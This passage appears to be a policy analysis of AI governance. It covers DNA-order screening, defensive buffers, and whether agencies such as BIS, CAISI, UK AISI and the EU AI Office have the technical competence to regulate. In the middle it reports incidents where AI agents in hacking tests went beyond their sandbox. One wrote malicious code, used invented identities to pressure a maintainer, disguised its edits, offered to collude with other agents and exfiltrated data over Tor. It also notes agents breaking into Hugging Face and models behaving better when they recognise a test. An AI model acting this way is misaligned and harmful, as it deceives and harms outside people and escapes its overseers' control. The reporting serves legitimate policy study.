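The United States nearly established a general screening rule by attaching conditions to research funding. Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, officials wrote a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material only from companies that screen orders. It covered pieces at least 200 letters of genetic code long, and that minimum length was due to fall to 50 in October 2026 so that buyers couldn't avoid screening by joining shorter pieces. The framework did not bind companies that sold only to private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise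 or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left buyers and sellers unsure which rules applied. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

Tests have found gaps in how companies screen DNA orders. In an experiment reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers had privately warned the software's makers beforehand, which gave them a small adaptation buffer. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

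*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes putting AI inside the DNA production process, where it could compare every order with an updated list of dangerous fragments and stop production if it found a match. But buyers can split an order between companies that don't share information, and laboratories can buy small machines that make DNA on the spot. A law would have to cover the machines as well as the companies.

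### Where preparation falls short

Some attacks get easier faster than defences improve. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI speeds up this comparison. A hospital may need weeks to test an update on a scanner that it can't switch off, and some industrial equipment never gets updates at all. Operators of such equipment can more realistically disconnect it from the internet, or practise working without the equipment, than hope for a patch.

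The exposure formula also assumes that defenders can start when the warning comes, but nobody can make a vaccine for a virus they haven't seen. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. A longer buffer doesn't help with that delay, but it does help with defences that work against many diseases, which a government can put in place before anyone knows which virus to expect. Toner suggests stocks of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks and research on universal flu vaccines.

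Toner doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

An open-weight release makes roughly the same capabilities available to attackers everywhere, but countries vary enormously in how well they can defend themselves. In 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's government computers and crippled its tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica is richer and better governed than most developing countries. A poorer country may have few security specialists, few engineers who can restart a damaged grid and no agency to coordinate them. If American officials judge a model safe to publish because American utilities are ready, they have not assessed the risk to people in that country.

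Early access has begun to reach some governments outside the richest countries. In September 2026 OpenAI offered Ukraine access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine has an experienced national response team, which handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, so it can use the tools well. Countries without such a team would need help building one first, which takes years.

Even rich countries leave some defences unfunded, because the people who would pay for them don't get most of the benefit. When a volunteer fixes free software, thousands of companies benefit. A small water utility has to raise its prices to pay for security that its customers never notice. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. In March 2023 the federal government told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry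 groups sued, partly over the cost, and the government withdrew the requirement that October. Adaptation may require less control over AI than the other tools do, but it can require just as much political authority over the rest of society.

The danger from AI systems themselves is harder to prepare for, though some defences against criminals also work against a runaway AI agent. For example, better-secured computers at Hugging Face would have made the July break-in by OpenAI's agents harder. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest measures for a slower kind of loss of control, in which institutions increasingly hand over decisions to AI. Governments could restrict automation in the most important roles, require human approval for certain decisions, protect whistleblowers and remove AI systems that do harm.

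That last remedy works only while people can still remove them. Society learned to make roads safer by studying thousands of crashes, but it might not get a second attempt after losing control of a very capable AI system. Toner is much less confident that society can adapt to this danger than to misuse. Some defences could also increase the danger. An AI agent protecting a power grid needs to inspect the grid's software and perhaps change it. If the agent went wrong, it would already have the access that an attacker would have to break in to get.

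## Whether political bodies have the technical competence

Chip rules, licences, inspections and security grants for water systems all depend on public officials using them sensibly. Sceptics who say that governments don't understand AI often combine four objections: officials can't judge the technology, they act too slowly, they depend on companies for information, and they may use technical powers for political ends. Only the first is strictly about competence. An agency can understand AI and still take three years to write a rule, and an official who wants to punish a company can do more damage if the agency is capable.

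The objections also need different remedies. Hiring engineers improves an agency's judgement but doesn't stop a minister from misusing their work.

### How well officials can judge the technology

In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain its business when users didn't pay for it. The exchange is weak evidence that politicians shouldn't regulate technology, though people still cite it as proof. Legislators already set up agencies and pay specialists to do technical work such as certifying aircraft and testing drugs.

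Congress used to have its own technology specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment, which was founded in 1972 and produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, so Congress saved about $22 million a year but lost about 140 permanent staff. Critics complained that the office's studies often came too late to affect a vote, and some Republicans resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Since 2019 a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some of the same work.

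BIS has the longest experience of today's agencies, but it has still made technical mistakes. Its first limits on AI chips, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but nearly all the computing speed of an H100, and sold it legally in China for about a year until BIS changed the limits. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on about 2,000 H800s.

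BIS now understands chips fairly well and mainly lacks people. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees for all its work, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The CyberScoop opinion piece *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) puts federal spending on enforcing export controls at $122 million in 2025. By comparison, the Supermicro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion of servers.

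The US testing centre, CAISI, has much less funding. For 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed.

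The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The centre has about $15 million, including a loan from another federal fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at roughly $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing time or offices.

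The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it hired a director in April who was gone within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

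Britain's AISI is better resourced. UK AISI's *About* page lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior staff have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it, without stating over how many years.

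The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It had about 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy. That year it offered contractors about €9 million to help it test models for dangerous abilities, which suggests it couldn't yet do all the testing itself.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fewer than 600 in 2024, for all export controls | About $235 million for 2026 | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Tests no models itself |
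| CAISI | Money for about 43 technical staff | About $15 million | As at BIS, with a few higher posts possible | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, before the new money | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Voluntary agreements, often before release |
| EU AI Office | About 125 in 2025, for all its work | About €46 million when it started | EU scales; specialists started at about €4,000 a month | Legal power to demand access, enforceable since August 2026 |

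UK AISI's research is the best evidence that a public body can judge this technology. Its estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in hacking is among the most careful available, and the journal *Science* published its large study of how AI models persuade people. The institute also appears to form its own judgments rather than repeat what developers tell it. When it tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously, but it said this wasn't enough to clear them, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

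Good testing also takes money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a finding that testers who give a model little computing power can underestimate its capabilities. A centre with CAISI's budget could therefore employ excellent people and still judge a model safer than it is.

### The British test of July 2026

The institute's worst failure came in one of its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran it 122 times with seven models. They left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as testers commonly do to find a model's full ability.

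Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and submitted it to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

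The institute's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first actions had taken place three days earlier, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access and didn't reconsider soon enough. Some of the instructions also contained an error that led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

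These are lapses of competence in the subject the institute exists to study, but they aren't unique to government. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the same month. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests that an outside evaluation partner had built for it. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system and the connection was live. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, also lists Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious failures within a few weeks.

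So the comparison doesn't favour leaving the work to companies, but it weakens the case for any plan that needs a public tester to handle the most dangerous models without error. The institute did more about its mistake than most regulators do about theirs. It detected the incident itself, published an account and planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR.

### Acting too slowly

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added such rules during negotiations. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, 64 months after the first draft. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every 6.5 months, as Pilz and colleagues estimated, that cost fell roughly 900-fold in that time.

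Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an American licensing system for AI could survive in court, but that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for it. An agency needs new powers from Congress before it can start. They also point out that governments tend to act after disasters, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator following a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

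Governments can move quickly when they skip the steps in which outsiders can correct a mistake. Lutnick's letter took effect the evening Anthropic received it, and BIS enforced its November rule on rented computing power before reading the public's comments. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this becomes a habit because decades of extra procedures and veto points have weakened the US government, making unilateral orders look like the only way to get anything done.

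They concede that their point is also a problem for their own position. Resilience requires Congress to approve funding and many agencies to work together, which the federal government does badly. The government's slowness is therefore as much an objection to preparing hospitals and power grids as it is to licensing models.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper problem. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Better experts can help a government recognize harm sooner, but not always early enough, since some effects appear only after millions of people use a product.

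Open weights make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a published model becomes impossible to recall within a day, while cars took decades to become entrenched. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out wrong. By that standard, officials who know little should favour releasing a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. His advice also counts against a permanent ban or a large new agency, since both are hard to undo.

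### Depending on companies for information

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't find out without their help, such as what was in the training data or how an unreleased version behaves. IFP reports that much of this knowledge stays secret for competitive reasons and that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and sanitised. Access to models is also uneven within the government. CISA, which protects critical infrastructure, still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected companies.

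According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that describes CAISI under its new official name, the centre works through voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its findings can decline to renew. Public bodies can also depend on developers for resources. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among those that raise the concern about biology.

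A legal right of access would reduce the problem. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model through an API or inspect its source code, and fine a company that refuses. Officials still have to know what to ask for, so this power works best for an agency that already has good engineers.

Such a right may also discourage developers from cooperating. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own AI security institute, which for now draws on staff from two existing regulators. LawAI warns that developers may withhold unreleased models from the institute if they fear that one of those regulators will use what they share to start an enforcement case. Germany could separate the institute's scientists from the regulators, as Britain does, but then the scientists who find a danger couldn't order anyone to fix it.

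Public testers depend least on developers when a model is open-weight, because they can examine it without the developer's help. But they can do this only after the model is released, so their findings come too late to prevent the release.

### Technical powers and political ends

In June 2026 Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in Washington, made through individual decisions without published rules. Companies had to work out both what the policy was and which officials were on good terms with each other. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though he had no direct responsibility for testing models. His department was also in dispute with the National Cyber Director over who should lead. That month's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose basis was disputed, fits the same pattern.

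The administration has since planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to two advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being near the president could bring the centre attention and money.

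There are signs that the centre's findings are being held back, though the same story's phrase "stopped publishing" is too strong. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the two White House advisers in June about reports that officials had told the centre to withhold its findings. Since then NIST has listed work on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harm, which is open for comment until February 2027. Results for American models seem to be missing, and those are the models a government might want to protect or punish.

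More expertise would not remove the risk that a political body abuses its power. The British institute isn't legally independent either, since it is a directorate of a government department with direct lines to the prime minister's office. It has less power to abuse because it can't block a release. A body that can block releases needs the safeguards that the secret US framework lacks, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

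### Hiring experts

Governments can't match the highest salaries at AI companies, but Britain has hired well with much less. UK AISI's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* shows how. The highest grade pays £145,000, of which only £74,605 is the ordinary civil service salary. The rest is a "technical allowance", and the post is outside the pay scale for other government technologists.

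At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is close to the $195,200 at the top of the ordinary US federal scale, so pay alone can't explain why the British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as CAISI could afford. A larger budget, computing power, early access to models and a stable mandate probably matter as much, and Congress could provide most of these. IFP also wants the most senior American researchers to earn more than the ordinary limit, and existing law allows this.

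German pay rules are stricter. LawAI suggests that Germany should set up its institute as a state-owned company, as it did with an agency that funds risky inventions. Parliament would still have to exempt the company from the rule against paying its staff more than comparable federal employees.

People hired from industry may want to go back, and an engineer who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. Waiting periods can limit this conflict of interest, but they make government jobs less attractive. The number of countries that can follow Britain is also limited, because only a few hundred people in the world can run the hardest tests and most of them already have jobs. Smaller states will do better to share results than to build their own institutes.

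### What disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing demand

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could carry out four popular proposals for regulating AI. The word "alignment" comes from AI safety, where it refers to whether a model pursues what its makers intended. A rule can similarly fail to reduce the risk that prompted it, or make matters worse.

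Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* is most critical of licensing. Licensing needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who must apply, and standards for testing a model before release. These would take months if not years to establish, according to the brief. Meanwhile, the burden would fall mostly on developers with little money, including some who do useful safety research.

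Many of the same concerns apply to the other proposals, to differing degrees. Registration demands the least skill, because officials only have to define who must register and keep a list, though the list prevents nothing by itself. Disclosure demands more, because checking whether a company's report is true takes the same testers that licensing does. Auditing needs a settled standard, like the rules accountants use to check a company's books, and none exists for how much testing shows that a model won't help to make a virus.

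The analysis is a good argument against assuming that a law will work because its title sounds right, but a weaker argument for waiting. The British institute was about a year old when the analysis appeared, and its record since shows that a government can build a strong testing team fairly quickly. However, there are still no criteria for refusing a licence, and hiring more testers won't produce them.

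### Private auditors and licensed regulators

If governments lack the skill, they could let private firms supply it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed this idea, which they call "regulatory markets". A legislature sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate. The government then licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

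The proposal would have well-paid specialists work on the rules and let them change methods without a new law. Clark's company would be among the customers, which is a reason to look closely at who would control whom, though it doesn't refute the idea.

Its main weakness is that the government has to recognise a bad regulator. That is fairly easy for car safety, since crashes are common and anyone can count them. Catastrophes are rare. If a regulator's clients have a yearly chance p of causing one, the chance of a clean record after n years is:

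(1 − p)^n

If a regulator has a 0.2% chance of failure each year, its chance of a clean record after ten years is 98%. At 2% a year, the chance is still 82%. A regulator ten times as dangerous as its rival would therefore usually look just as good. Officials would have to judge regulators by their methods and near misses, which requires the expertise that the market was meant to replace, though less of it than testing every model themselves would.

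Competition can also reward leniency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

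The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors. Judging by Gujarat, this would work better if the Commerce Department chose the auditor and collected the fee. A state may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for independent monitors in AI laboratories and for emergency shutdowns. Private auditors would make technical errors too, as Anthropic's evaluation partner did, so the law should also require them to report their own incidents.

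### Rules that need little technical judgement

Legislators can also write rules that a clerk could apply. For example, a law could require a developer to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for 60 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Officials could check compliance without understanding neural networks, and they would have little room to favour a friendly company. Simple rules thus help with political abuse and delay as well as with lack of skill.

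Simple rules work less well as a substitute for judgement about danger. The 60-day rule would delay a harmless translation model for as long as one that can design a virus. The law could exempt weak models, but somebody would then have to define "weak". Companies also design products to fit a simple rule, as Nvidia did with the H800. A legislature can reduce this problem by having specialists revise the numbers in the rule every year. A few dozen people could do that, while examining every new model would take hundreds.

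### Who should decide which risks are acceptable

Another reply is that these decisions are only partly technical. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody start an epidemic, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that risk in return for cheaper software or new medicines, because people disagree about it for reasons unrelated to engineering.

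Other dangerous industries already divide the work this way. Britain's safety regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for people living near a plant, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. These limits are judgments that no experiment could have produced, and engineers calculate whether a given plant meets them.

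The choice between an absolute and a marginal standard for releasing models is of the same kind, as is a decision to accept more risk abroad, in countries with weak defences, for a benefit at home. If governments don't make these choices, developers will. Developers may have the best engineers in the world, but they profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm.

This argument establishes who has the right to decide, but a government with that right can still decide badly. It also assumes that somebody can supply a usable estimate. Chemical plant operators have decades of failure records, while AI experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred. An official who must choose which expert to believe is making a technical judgement. Values also enter through details that look technical, such as how many times a model must fail to build a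 weapon before a tester declares it unable to. Politicians need enough specialists of their own to notice when such a detail decides a political question.

### The expertise that each tool demands

The objection that political bodies lack technical competence is strongest against a release licence that depends on testing each model. It is fairly weak against counting chips, collecting reports or repairing ordinary software. Several bodies have either the skill to use a tool or the power to use it, but not both.

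| Tool | Expertise it demands | Whether a body can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Chip design, supply chains, detective work | Partly; BIS knows chips but has too few investigators |
| Export controls on models | Judging what a model can do and who could obtain it | Weakly; BIS tests no models and would depend on CAISI or the NSA |
| Release licence based on tests | Hacking, biology, safeguards, and criteria for refusal | Not in one place; UK AISI has testers but no power to refuse, the EU AI Office has powers but fewer testers, and CAISI is short of both |
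| Registration, disclosure and incident reports | Little to collect them, much more to check them | Yes for collecting, in California and the EU; checking is thin |
| Chip location checks | Network timing and hardware security | Chipmakers could; BIS would have to build a team to investigate alarms |
| Checks on cloud customers | Mostly accounting and proof of identity | Yes; cloud companies already hold the records |
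| Testing of open-weight models | The same testing skills as a licence, without the developer's consent | Yes; UK AISI and CAISI both do it |
| Private auditors | Testing skills, plus officials able to spot a bad auditor | Some testing firms exist; no public body yet licenses them for AI |
| Agreements between states | Diplomacy, shared tests, inspection of data centres | Partly; the network of institutes excludes China, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA |
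| Screening of DNA orders | Genetics and databases of dangerous sequences | Yes in industry; the United States has no agency that enforces it on every seller |
| Patching, backups and recovery | Ordinary security and engineering | Yes in large companies and some national centres; rarely in small utilities or poorer countries |
| Criminal law and liability | Courts that can weigh expert evidence | Yes, though only after the harm |
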